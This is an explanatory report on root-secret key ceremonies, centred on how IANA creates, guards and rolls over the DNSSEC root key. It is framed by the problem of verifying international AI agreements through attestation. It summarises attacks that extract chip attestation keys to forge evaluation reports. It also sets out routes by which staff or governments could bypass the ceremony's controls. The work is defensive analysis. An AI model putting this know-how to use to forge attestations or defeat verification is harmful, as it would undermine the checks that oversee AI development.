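# Multinational key ceremonies as precedents for jointly generated root secrets

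## What is a root secret, and why hold a ceremony to create one?

A root secret is a private key or other secret value on which trust in a whole system depends. The internet's domain name system, electronic passports, and chips that can prove remotely what they are all rely on root secrets. Anyone who learns a root secret can produce statements that everyone who relies on the system will accept as genuine, so organisations often create these secrets in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure for creating, using or destroying a secret in front of witnesses who keep a record.

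Most ceremonies serve an organisation that its users already more or less trust. Creating a secret is harder when rivals must all rely on it. Suppose two governments have agreed on limits to AI development and want to test each other's models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes running the tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Only code that both sides had approved would run there, and neither side would see the other's data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a digital signature would then confirm that the results came from the approved program. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

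Those parties were cooperating, but rival states must rely almost entirely on the signature, which is only as trustworthy as its key is secret. A government that knows the key can run any program and sign a false report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) points out that nothing in the design of today's systems prevents a chipmaker and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations together. The colluders could add a counterfeit machine to a network, possibly without anyone noticing, though they could not necessarily read a computation already running on someone else's machine.

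### Keys, signatures and attestation

Public-key cryptography gives each signer a linked pair of keys. Verisign, the company that maintains the top level of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), explains that the private key generates signatures and must be closely guarded, while the public key verifies them and can be shared openly. A signature is a number computed from a message and the private key. If anyone alters the message, verification fails, and there is no practical way to derive the private key from the public one. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the private key signed, but not who that was or how many copies of the key exist.

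Users also need to know that a public key is the right one. Usually they check a certificate signed with another key, then check that key against a certificate signed with a third, and so on up to the trust anchor, the public key that relying parties accept without further proof. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *trust anchor* as an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed. Ólafur Guðmundsson, an engineering manager at the network company Cloudflare who has served as an officer in the DNS ceremonies, gives a similar reason for holding them. The DNS root has no parent that could vouch for it, so users have to take it on trust, and strict public procedure gives them grounds to do so. Without a further signature to check, they have to rely on evidence about people, rooms and equipment.

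Operators usually keep a private key this important in a hardware security module (HSM) rather than on an ordinary computer. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and signs with them but does not release them unencrypted. The private half of the DNS root key, for example, is stored in HSMs inside locked safes in locked rooms.

Attestation applies the same method to a chip, which signs a statement identifying its hardware and the software it runs. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call this statement evidence in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference model from the internet's main technical standards body. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. The evidence builds up in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, and that program measures the operating system before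 handing over control. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so claims about it come from an outside endorser, typically the manufacturer. This chain therefore also ends in something the relying party must accept on trust.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root seed of an AMD EPYC server processor of the Milan generation. AMD derives the chip's signing key by hashing this seed repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Anyone who steals the seed can therefore compute the key for every firmware version and forge a valid report for any of them. An old key alone is not enough to compute a newer one, because nobody can practically run the hash backwards. Each chip has its own seed, so the theft does not expose AMD's other processors.

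However, an attacker may need the key from only one chip. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that intercepts the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract a certification key from a single, fully updated Intel machine, then signed any reports they wanted for software that ran with no protection. The standard attacker in *TEE Anchor* (2026) has one such machine, extracts its key and persuades a verifier that the work is running in a trustworthy organisation's data centre. Intel's *TEE.fail* announcement (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre, but a government whose rival owns the data centre would still be exposed to these attacks.

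### A joint secret from three strings

Keys begin as random numbers, and a key is only as good as it is unpredictable. Cryptographers call this unpredictability entropy and usually measure it as min-entropy. A source has *k* bits of min-entropy if an attacker's best single guess succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. NIST's *Recommendation for Cryptographic Key Generation* treats a password as having zero entropy unless an approved random generator produced it.

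If three parties distrust one another's random numbers, they can mix them. Let each supply a string of bits, and combine the strings with the operation XOR (written ⊕), which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. With four-bit strings:

- Party A supplies 1011.
- Party B supplies 0110.
- Party C supplies 1100.
- The joint value is K = 1011 ⊕ 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 0001.

If B and C conspire against A, they know their own strings, and therefore 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 1010, but they don't know A's. To them, A's string is equally likely to be any of sixteen. XOR with 1010 sends those sixteen strings to sixteen different values of K, so K is also equally likely to be any of them, and the conspirators have learned nothing about it. Choosing their own strings deliberately, such as all zeros, would not help them. With 256-bit strings, the same argument leaves 2<sup>256</sup> candidates.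 By the same logic, NIST's rule for combining keys by XOR requires at least one component to come from a method with as much min-entropy as the finished key needs.

The argument holds only if A's string stays hidden until the others have fixed theirs. Suppose C waits, sees the other two strings, 1011 and 0110, and wants K to be 0000. C can submit 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101, which makes K 0000 even though A chose its string honestly and at random.

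Commitments close this gap. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, hiding its content until the sender opens it and preventing the sender from changing that content. A party can publish a hash of its string combined with random padding, then later reveal the string and the padding. The idea goes back to Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), whose example is a divorced couple in different cities tossing a coin for the car. With three parties, each publishes a commitment, waits until all three are published, then opens its own and checks the others.

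One of the two remaining loopholes is copying. B can republish A's commitment as its own and later repeat A's opening. A's and B's strings are then identical, and XORing them gives all zeros, so K equals C's string, which C picked in advance. NIST requires the components to be independent of one another, and a ceremony can prevent plain copying by making each party include its name in what it commits to.

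The other loophole is that the last party to open already knows the result and can refuse to finish if it dislikes it. If the others then start again, a party that wants the final bit to be 0 raises its chance from one half to three quarters with a single walkout. Laur (2008), in *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping*, therefore states the protocol's basic guarantee only for cheaters who do not halt early. Blum's solution was a judge who would collect the signed messages and force the protocol to completion, but rival governments have no such judge.

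A more basic limit is that all three parties know K once they have opened their strings, which is fine for a coin toss but makes K useless as a private key. Under NIST's approach, the components stay secret and a key-generating module combines them, so everyone must trust the one device that holds the whole key. The alternative is never to assemble the secret anywhere. In a trusted setup, the one-time generation of public parameters for certain cryptographic proofs, each participant can work its own randomness into public values without disclosing it. In threshold signing, as Allen and colleagues describe it, several parties hold pieces of a private key and sign together without any of them reconstructing it.

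### What a ceremony can promise

People speak of a "secure" ceremony as if that were one property. At least four different promises hide in the word:

- Nobody knew the secret when it came into being.
- Nobody can copy it later.
- Nobody can use it alone.
- It will still be there when its users need it.

A procedure can keep one of these and break another. The XOR exercise concerns only who knows the secret when it is created. The attack on AMD's chips involved later copying. Outsiders cannot check whether anyone at AMD ever saw the seed, but even if nobody did, the attack extracted it from the finished product years afterwards, and no improvement in how AMD generated it would have helped. The rule against lone use is enforced mostly through locks and staffing. Under the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) of IANA, the body that operates the DNS root key, a ceremony's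 administrator may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness, and separate role-holders keep the combinations to the safes.

Availability conflicts with the other three promises. The usual way to make sure a key survives a fire is to keep a backup, but that creates another copy to protect. A signing key has to last for years, so its guardians need all four promises at once. The secret behind a trusted setup has no further use once the public parameters exist, and its makers want it gone. Because they don't need availability, their problem is much easier than that of anyone who has to run a signing key.

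### Three counts

Claims such as "no single party controls the key" are too loose for comparing one arrangement with another. Three numbers do better.

The misuse count is the number of parties who must collude to misuse the secret. The blocking count is the number who must refuse in order to stop its legitimate use. The detection count is the number who must be honest for misuse to be discovered.

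If *n* parties hold shares of a key and any *t* of them can sign, then *t* colluders can misuse the key and *n* − *t* + 1 refusals can block its use. With five holders and a threshold of three, it takes three holders to misuse the key and three to block it. If all five must sign, misuse requires all five, but any single holder can block the key's use. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so designers who want both to be high need more holders.

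The one-honest-participant guarantee is the extreme case, in which the misuse count equals the number of participants. The secret stays safe if at least one of them follows the procedure, even if all the others collude. If two hostile governments share a signing key with this much protection against misuse, each can also veto its use.

Whether misuse can be detected depends on whether it leaves a trace, which *n* and *t* do not determine. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* assigns an internal witness to check that the administrator follows the script and to record every deviation. One honest witness can be enough to detect misuse that happens in the room and looks like a deviation. But a report signed with a stolen attestation key carries the same valid signature as a real one, so checking the signature would not reveal the misuse, however many honest people checked it.

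How participants are counted also matters, because five officers who would all obey the same government act as one party when that government gives the order.

### Witnessed and jointly generated secrets

Ceremonies fall into two families, and the difference lies in where the randomness comes from.

In a witnessed ceremony, a device makes the key while outsiders compare each step with the script. The outsiders may also hold credentials the device needs to operate. The DNS ceremonies, which began in 2010, work this way. Company staff, outside volunteers, auditors and occasional guests watch someone take a hardware security module (HSM) out of its safe, and the volunteers' smart cards activate it. The witnesses can confirm that the right equipment came out, that the operator ran the expected program, and that nobody added a step. But they cannot see how the sealed module generates random numbers.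 An HSM with a rigged generator, whose output its maker could predict, would pass even a flawless ceremony, however many witnesses attended and however honest they were.

A jointly generated secret is made from the participants' own randomness. Each of them can roll dice at home if they trust nothing else, and each has a reason to trust the result that does not depend on anyone else's good faith. This is why the one-honest-participant guarantee belongs to this family. Joint generation is also more demanding mathematically, because the secret must be of a kind that people can build from separate contributions without ever assembling it in one place. A contributor's good randomness does not protect a key that is later held whole in a single device.

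A ceremony can combine separate contributions with a shared device. Three governments could each bring a random string to a jointly guarded HSM, which would XOR the strings, as NIST's method allows. If the device works as documented, one honestly generated string is enough to make the key unpredictable. If the device ignores the strings and outputs a number its maker chose, the three delegations have only witnessed the key's creation without contributing to it, and they may have no way to tell.

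## How is the DNSSEC root key created, guarded, used and replaced?

The root key of the Domain Name System is created in a witnessed ceremony. A single HSM generates the key from its own random numbers, and the outsiders in the room can only watch other people operate the device. IANA has used this arrangement since 2010, through a jammed safe lock, a pandemic and a change of HSM supplier. It has replaced the key twice, most recently in October 2026.

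### From the root key to a web address

The DNS translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its original design had no strong way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so engineers added signatures, in what are called the DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC). Resolvers, the servers that internet providers and companies use to look up names for their users, do most of the checking. A resolver that validates signatures rejects any answer whose signature fails the check.

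At the top of the system is the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .jp. Two organisations hold keys for it. IANA, which an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN runs, holds the key signing key (KSK), and the public half of the KSK is DNSSEC's trust anchor. Verisign holds the zone signing key (ZSK). As Verisign explains, the KSK serves only to sign keys, while the ZSK serves to sign all the other records in the root zone. To check the address of example.org, a resolver works downwards:

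1. It starts with the public KSK, which its operator or software supplier has already installed.
2. It fetches the root's key set, which includes Verisign's public ZSK, and checks IANA's signature on the set against the KSK.
3. It uses the ZSK to check the root's record for .org, which contains a hash of .org's own key signing key.
4. It repeats the procedure with .org's keys to reach example.org.

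Somebody who stole the KSK could sign a key set containing their own ZSK, then forge everything below it for any resolver they could send false answers to. Somebody who stole Verisign's ZSK could also forge records in the root zone, for as long as a KSK signature covered that key. IANA's ceremonies protect only the KSK. IANA bars anyone who helps control one key from helping control the other.

This division of labour lets the KSK stay offline. Verisign's systems sign the root zone every day and replace the ZSK every quarter, but IANA normally needs the KSK at only four ceremonies a year.

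### A ceremony in Culpeper

IANA keeps the KSK at two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and alternates ceremonies between them. Each has a full set of equipment and its own seven crypto officers, the outside volunteers whose smart cards activate the HSM. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) is the public record of the ceremony held in Culpeper on 12 November 2026 to sign Verisign's keys for the first quarter of 2027. The ceremony began at 1 p.m. and was scheduled for four and a half hours, with the following day in reserve.

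IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out the rules for a signing ceremony. Verisign first sends a key signing request, a file with the public keys it wants signed. Each key set in the file carries a signature made with the active ZSK, which proves that the sender has the matching private key. The signing computer has no network connection, so IANA's staff carry the file to it on removable media. Before they load the file, they confirm its hash with Verisign over a separate channel, such as a phone call. Otherwise, someone who had broken into the web server that received the request could substitute their own keys.

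Reaching the KSK takes at least seven people in four roles. The ceremony administrator and the internal witness enter the safe room together. Inside, one safe security controller opens the safe holding the HSMs, and another opens the safe holding the deposit boxes. IANA appoints two people to each controller's post so that one person's illness does not stop the ceremony. Three crypto officers then unlock their own deposit boxes with metal keys that they keep between ceremonies. Each box holds a smart card in a numbered, tamper-evident bag.

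An officer therefore takes home a key to a box, while the card stays in the building. Three stolen keys would be of little use without a way into the safe room and the safe. But IANA's staff have custody of the cards at all times, and only locked boxes in their own facility keep them from the cards.

The officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time and enter a PIN. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the PIN for every card must be 11223344. The policy is public, so the PIN provides no protection, and control depends on the cards, the boxes and the people. The policy also requires enough officers to remain present while the HSM is active. Their presence matters because the cards unlock the HSM but don't determine what it signs, so the officers also have to watch what the administrator enters.

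Verisign needs signatures covering about 90 days, which IANA divides into nine ten-day slots. During the ceremony, the HSM signs a separate key set for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next by 11 days. Verisign can then run the root zone for a quarter without the KSK. IANA may use the KSK only to sign the root's key set or to prove that it holds the private key.

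The November ceremony produced more than one set of signatures because IANA was replacing the KSK. There were four signing runs, according to the logs: one to move to the next phase of the replacement, one to prolong the current phase, and two to back out. The first and last runs are timestamped fourteen minutes apart. Signing takes up very little of a ceremony, and most of the time is spent getting to the HSM and checking what will happen there.

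The signed file goes back to Verisign, whose staff check it against the public trust anchor before using it. IANA broadcasts the ceremony live and afterwards posts footage from three audit cameras, the script with the administrator's annotations, and logs from the signing computer and the HSM. It also publishes the computer's operating system with a hash, so an outsider can check that the published copy matches the one in the recording. If somebody opens one of the numbered bags in the months between ceremonies, the participants in the next ceremony should find a damaged seal or the wrong number.

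An independent accounting firm audits the whole operation once a year, and IANA publishes the result. This is a fairly ordinary arrangement for a company that wants to reassure its customers. IANA pays for the audit, and its management decides, with the auditor's input, what to do about any deficiencies.

### One device makes the key

The KSK is an RSA key. To make one, a device picks two large prime numbers at random and multiplies them. The product, which is 2,048 bits long for the KSK, becomes part of the public key. The primes remain secret because anyone who knows them can calculate the private key. IANA requires tests that leave a probability below 2<sup>−100</sup> that either number is not prime, but these tests don't show whether anyone could have predicted the numbers.

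All of this happens inside one HSM, at a ceremony scheduled for the purpose. The crypto officers and a second group of volunteers, the recovery key share holders, are called trusted community representatives (TCRs). The officers' cards activate the HSM, and the share holders guard pieces of another key, which protects the KSK's backups. Neither group handles the KSK or contributes randomness to it, so neither protects against an HSM with a rigged random number generator.

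IANA addresses that risk mainly through certification. The policy accepts HSMs that meet level 4 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic devices, or level 3 of its successor, FIPS 140-3, as well as devices still under FIPS 140-3 review. This is a reasonable basis for confidence for users who trust the American testing programme and the manufacturer. A government that trusted neither could send a crypto officer to watch the ceremony, but this would give it no assurance about the HSM itself.

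### Backups, bags and five of seven

The generation ceremony also produces backups, because a key that existed in only one HSM could be lost with it. With the older Keyper HSMs, the administrator exports the KSK, encrypted with a storage master key, onto smart cards. The newer HSMs, from the French company Thales, copy the KSK onto backup HSMs, and a domain key controls which devices can take part. Each of the two facilities, including the one where the ceremony took place, receives two backups.

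IANA's staff seal the backups in signed and labelled tamper-evident bags before carrying them out of the secure area, and only staff in a trusted role may act as couriers. If anyone loses track of a bag on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service. It also may not publish the key as a trust anchor until every copy has reached its safe. IANA can follow these rules with little disruption because no one uses a new key yet. If it discards one, it only has to hold another ceremony, whereas discarding a key in use would affect every validating resolver on the internet.

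The storage master key and the domain key also need protection, since either could give access to the backups. An HSM generates each key and splits it into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. The standard method, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, is easiest to see with two holders. A straight line is chosen that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and each holder receives one point on it. The two points together determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere.

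For five of seven, a curve with more freedom takes the place of the line:

f(x) = s + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x² + a<sub>3</sub>x³ + a<sub>4</sub>x⁴

Here s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(7). Five values determine the curve and therefore the secret, which is f(0). If the arithmetic uses a suitable finite set of numbers, four values leave every possible s equally likely.

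The seven share holders keep their pieces in tamper-evident bags in different parts of the world. Five of them could rebuild the key that encrypts the backups, but they would still need a backup to decrypt. Removing one from the safe requires a ceremony administrator, an internal witness and a safe security controller. Staff who stole a backup without the share holders' help would have only an encrypted copy.

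If three of the seven shares are lost, the remaining four cannot reconstruct the secret, so IANA asks every holder to prove possession once a year. It has separate procedures for replacing lost shares while an HSM still works. In April 2024, it replaced two of the holders and issued new cards.

Every working HSM contains the complete private KSK, and every backup contains a complete encrypted copy. Threshold signing would avoid this by never assembling the key.

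The plan for a total loss of the KSK depends on the ceremony schedule, which requires IANA to hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the start of the quarter it covers. If participants discovered at a ceremony that the key was lost, Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. IANA would have 48 hours to publish a new trust anchor, and resolver operators would get at least 30 days to install it. A resolver whose operator missed the deadline would stop working.

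### A jammed lock, a pandemic and an abandoned key

So far, most practical problems with the KSK have involved availability. In February 2020, a jammed safe lock delayed a ceremony by a few days. The delay did not harm users because the root zone was still using signatures from the previous ceremony.

The pandemic was a more serious test, since the crypto officers normally travel to the facility. Wessels and Arends, engineers at Verisign and ICANN, write in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that remote attendance had to replace in-person ceremonies in 2021. But IANA was already preparing in April 2020, when it changed its policy to allow signatures for more than the usual period. Under the current policy, signatures normally may not expire more than 180 days ahead. If IANA has reason to doubt that it can hold the next ceremonies, it may sign further in advance and hold the extra signatures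 until they come within the limit. IANA, Verisign and the senior managers of both must agree.

Signing ahead gives IANA more time but somewhat weakens security. A KSK signature certifies a particular ZSK for a set period. If someone later stole that ZSK, IANA could not recall a signature that had already leaked. It therefore keeps future signatures confidential until it publishes them.

Remote attendance also weakens the rule that three officers must take part. An officer on a video link can't unlock a deposit box or insert a card, so someone in the room has to do it instead. Under the practice statement, IANA's own management can approve exceptions to the normal controls in a disaster, provided that IANA limits them to what signing requires, documents them and records who handled what. Most internet users would probably prefer such exceptions to a root zone with expired signatures. Rival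 governments sharing a key would first have to agree on who may declare a disaster, because whoever has that power can suspend the rules that protect the others.

The pandemic also disrupted the schedule for replacing the key. ICANN and Verisign had originally planned to replace it every three years, so the next replacement would have been in 2021. IANA eventually generated a successor, KSK-2023, and imported it at the second facility in July 2023, but never put it into service. According to Wessels and Arends, the HSMs that held it were nearing the end of their support, and IANA retired the key and chose a new supplier.

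IANA revised its policy in March 2024 so that Keyper and Thales HSMs could operate side by side. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a list of past and planned events, IANA introduced successor HSMs and generated KSK-2024 on 26 April 2024. It began destroying old HSMs as part of the ceremonies in 2026, two in Culpeper in April and two in El Segundo in August.

A root secret can thus be generated in a sound ceremony and still fail for commercial reasons. No one has reported a flaw in KSK-2023 itself, but a key that cannot safely leave its device depends on the manufacturer's willingness to keep supporting that device. The change of supplier also means that DNSSEC's users must trust a different random number generator, which most of them have probably never heard of.

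### The first replacement

Replacing the KSK, called a rollover, is difficult because resolvers all over the world store the trust anchor and IANA controls none of them. If a resolver lacks the new public key when the signatures change, its users may lose access to every domain name.

Many resolvers update their trusted keys automatically. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that a resolver can accept a new key after it has appeared for a time in a key set signed with the current one. The waiting period is 30 days, so a thief who has the current KSK would have to keep a resolver supplied with forged answers for a month to install a successor of their own. Other resolvers receive the new key through software updates or from an administrator who enters it by hand.

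ICANN had planned to replace the original key, in use since 2010, on 11 October 2017. It postponed the change because engineers were seeing confusing signals at the root servers, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). Some resolvers send these servers a list of the keys they trust. *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, notes that these signals are only indirectly connected to the resolvers behind them and to any harm to users. A worrying signal might come from a test machine that nobody uses or from a server with a million customers.

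The change went ahead a year later, on 11 October 2018. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption. ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages that might have been related, and had not established the cause of either. A shortage of complaints is weak evidence of minimal disruption, since users whose connections fail may blame their provider, but a widespread failure would have been hard to miss.

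In January 2019 IANA marked the old key as revoked, which tells resolvers to remove it from their trust anchors. *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (CircleID, 2019) describes a sharp rise in requests for the root's key set after the revocation, which everyone involved had expected to pass without incident. Verisign's root servers received roughly 15 million of these requests a day before the key changed in 2018 and about 75 million a day afterwards. By 21 March 2019 they were receiving 1.15 billion a day, nearly 7% of their normal traffic. The servers coped, but the revocation revealed that some of the software that depended on the trust anchor was behaving in a way its designers had not foreseen.

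### The replacement of 11 October 2026

IANA allowed far more time for the second replacement. It made the new public key available as a trust anchor in July 2024, after the private key had reached both facilities, and added it to the root zone 21 months before using it. This gave software suppliers time to distribute the key. When IANA announced the schedule, it also said that having a successor in place meant it could bring the change forward if it had to.

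| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates KSK-2024 |
| 17 July 2024 | IANA imports the key at its second facility |
| 11 January 2025 | The public key appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should now trust it |
| 12 August 2026 | IANA holds the ceremony that covers the fourth quarter |
| 11 October 2026 | Signatures made with KSK-2024 replace those made with the old key |
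| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key, KSK-2017 |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of KSK-2017 |

The three changes to the root zone, which also appear in a schedule from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, all fall on the eleventh of a month. IANA's quarters start on the first day of January, April, July and October, and the first ten-day slot still uses the old arrangement, so the new one starts with the second slot, on the eleventh. In the cycle that includes the revocation, the old key signs alongside the new one a last time to authenticate its own removal.

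Nobody had to open a safe on 11 October, because the August ceremony in El Segundo had already produced the quarter's signatures and Verisign only had to publish the right one. Because signing is separate from publication, IANA can postpone or reverse any phase up to the revocation if something goes wrong, provided that the ceremony has produced signatures for the alternatives. This is why there were four signing runs in Culpeper.

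Before the change, APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) again used signals from resolvers to examine whether every validating resolver had installed the new key. ICANN (2026) warned in May that operators with old software or manually configured trust anchors were most at risk. In those cases, the 21 months help only if someone remembers the resolver and updates it.

The new signatures went into use at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN had also received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them. It is too early to call the replacement trouble-free. The old key has yet to be revoked, and in 2019 the biggest surprise came after that step.

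KSK-2017 was in use for eight years, although its nominal life was five. IANA does not intend to wait as long before the next replacement. On 30 April 2027, the day after it plans to delete the old key, it expects to introduce six new HSMs and generate KSK-2027.

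## How many people or governments would have to collude to misuse the DNSSEC root key?

Under IANA's rules, misusing the KSK takes at least seven people. IANA says in its practice statement that if 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest, the chance of finding a group that would collaborate is below one in a million. A recalculation gives roughly the same figure. But the figure assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, and that nobody can sign without the outside volunteers. A government with power over IANA's staff and buildings could make both assumptions false and then misuse the key without accomplices.

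### One in a million

The calculation gives the probability that the dishonest people include everyone needed for a theft, if each trusted person independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest.

At either facility, a theft requires at least three of the seven crypto officers. If C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k officers from seven, the probability that three or more are dishonest is the sum, for k from 3 to 7, of

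C(7,k) × 0.05<sup>k</sup> × 0.95<sup>7−k</sup>

which comes to about 0.0038. The thieves also need somebody to open each of the two safes. Each safe has two controllers, so the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and the chance for both safes is 0.0975², or about 0.0095. The administrator and the witness contribute 0.05 each:

0.0038 × 0.0095 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00000009

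That is about 9 in 100 million, eleven times better than IANA claims.

The margin depends partly on staffing. Alongside its claim, IANA gives the number of officers and controllers but not the number of people qualified to act as administrator or witness. Each extra candidate helps conspirators who can influence the duty roster. The chance is about 0.7 in a million with three people qualified for each role and 1.2 in a million with four, in which case the claim narrowly fails. A thief can also choose between two facilities, which could nearly double either figure.

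The assumed 5% rate of dishonesty affects the probability of collusion more than the roster does. Because seven people must all be dishonest, a small change in the rate has a large effect. At 10%, the probability is about 9 in a million, a hundred times higher than at 5%. Even with a single administrator and a single witness, it exceeds one in a million at a rate of just over 7%. IANA offers 5% as an assumption, and it is hard to imagine a survey precise enough to distinguish it from 7%.

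A thief could also obtain the KSK from a backup, but would need three dishonest staff to remove the encrypted backup and five share holders to decrypt it. The chance of finding the three staff is about 240 in a million and of finding the five share holders 6 in a million, so the chance of finding both groups is about 1.5 in a billion. IANA's claim therefore holds for complete routes to the KSK, which is presumably what IANA meant. It is wrong if read literally, because IANA applies it to a group collaborating "in any of these constellations", which would include the three staff alone.

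This calculation covers only the chance that IANA happens to appoint seven dishonest people. Real conspirators would also have to find one another, which makes a theft less likely than the figure suggests. The formula also leaves out an attacker who identifies the right people and bribes or threatens them, which makes a theft more likely.

### One employer, one government and a drill

The administrator, the witness and the two controllers make up four of the seven people. They work in buildings in the United States, as employees or contractors of ICANN or of the affiliate that performs IANA's functions with ICANN's staff and facilities. If the US government could compel the organisation to cooperate, it wouldn't have to corrupt these four people one by one. Their factors in the calculation would become 1, leaving only the officers' factor of 0.0038, or one chance in 266, which is about 42,000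 times the original probability.

One of the seven officers at Culpeper is American. If that officer had to obey as well, the US government would need only two of the other six, and the chance of finding them is about one in thirty. American law might not permit such an order, but a rival government deciding whether to rely on the key would probably plan for the case in which the order was legal or nobody checked whether it was legal.

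The officers' consent isn't strictly necessary either. Kolkman (2015), a crypto officer at the time, wrote in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* that in an emergency ICANN's staff would drill open the deposit boxes, rip the tamper-evident bags and activate the HSM with the smart cards. This is deliberate, because the KSK has to remain usable if the officers can't come. Under its current policy, IANA must still keep everything needed to activate an HSM at each facility and have emergency procedures for when too few volunteers can attend a ceremony.

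With a drill, four employees are enough. The table compares the possibilities, assuming 5% dishonesty and a single candidate for administrator and for witness.

| Route | Who still has to be dishonest | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation | Three officers, a controller for each safe, the administrator and the witness | 0.09 in a million |
| Theft of a backup | Five share holders, one controller, the administrator and the witness | 0.0015 in a million |
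| Staff drill the boxes | A controller for each safe, the administrator and the witness | 24 in a million |
| A government compels the staff | Three officers | 3,800 in a million |
| A government compels the staff, who drill the boxes | Nobody | Certain |

An officer's metal key therefore cannot prevent a signature, but anyone who bypasses the officer has to leave damage behind. Kolkman describes the ceremony as partly an audit, in which the officers look for opened bags and signs of forced entry, and he testifies that he found none at the 23rd ceremony. Detection requires only one honest officer, who can raise the alarm after finding a drilled lock. But each facility holds ceremonies only twice a year, so the alarm could come six months late. Cameras and access logs might reveal the intrusion sooner, although the same staff look after those.

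Six months would be more than enough, because the intruders would need only a single signature on a key set containing their own ZSK and wouldn't have to extract the KSK. IANA's limits on how long a signature may last are rules for its staff, which the officers' cards don't enforce. Somebody alone with an activated HSM could sign a key set valid for years. Resolvers would accept it until they stopped trusting the KSK, so IANA would have to replace the KSK quickly.

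The published PIN removes another obstacle. If each officer had chosen a secret PIN, a thief who drilled out a card couldn't use it. A common PIN makes sense because a card still works if its officer dies or forgets the number, but it also means that the staff don't need any particular officer.

None of these calculations includes the manufacturer of the HSM. The device's internal software enforces the rule that three cards must be present, so a manufacturer that had hidden a way around this rule would need only access to the device. If it had rigged the random number generator, it wouldn't need access, because it could generate the likely keys itself and check each against the published public key. Adding a second supplier would not help as long as each device held a complete key, because either manufacturer could then compromise it. None of this is evidence that Thales or its predecessor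 tampered with the devices.

### Two buildings in one country

A serving crypto officer raised the question of jurisdiction in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Facilities on both American coasts protect against an earthquake or a fire, the officer wrote, but leave the whole system under one political authority. If the US government restricted access, it could keep the foreign volunteers from doing their job. The officer suggested considering other locations, such as sites near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

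This objection is mainly about blocking, but it also makes the drill more worrying. A government that turned the foreign officers away at the border would create the shortage of volunteers for which IANA has emergency procedures. The staff could then keep signing without the outsiders who are supposed to be watching, and the internet would keep working.

A facility in Geneva would make the KSK harder to block, since no single government could close every site, but it wouldn't make the key harder to misuse. The new site would need its own cards, safes, and HSM containing the complete KSK, so the Swiss government could misuse the key alone, as the American government can today.

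ICANN's case for the present design rests on acceptance and continuity. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* says volunteers are invited to improve confidence in DNSSEC and acceptance of it among the wider internet community. In a letter to the US government, Dengate Thrush (2009), then ICANN's chairman, argued that the community was most likely to support an arrangement in which ICANN managed the KSK process. These claims about whom people will trust have held up fairly well for ordinary users. Volunteers have attended the ceremonies since 2010, and the root zone has remained signed.

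CircleID's *DNSSEC Root Signature Almost There* called the volunteers' role an attempt at formal transparency that was far from essential. On this view, subverted root signatures should worry only those who distrust the US government and its partners and also regard their own traffic as a specific target. Most people don't fit that description, but a rival government fits it closely.

The volunteers are at least a varied group. IANA's list for November 2026 has 21 people in active posts, from 17 countries:

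- In Culpeper, the crypto officers come from Australia, Chile, the Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, the United States and Zimbabwe.
- In El Segundo, they come from Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, the Philippines, Sweden and Tanzania.
- Two of the seven recovery key share holders are American, and the others come from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago.

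Another twelve people are in reserve, including five Americans and three Dutch. The 23 retired volunteers, including former reserves, came from 16 countries, and six were American. The only Russian on the list served as a crypto officer in El Segundo from 2010 to 2023, when a German replaced him.

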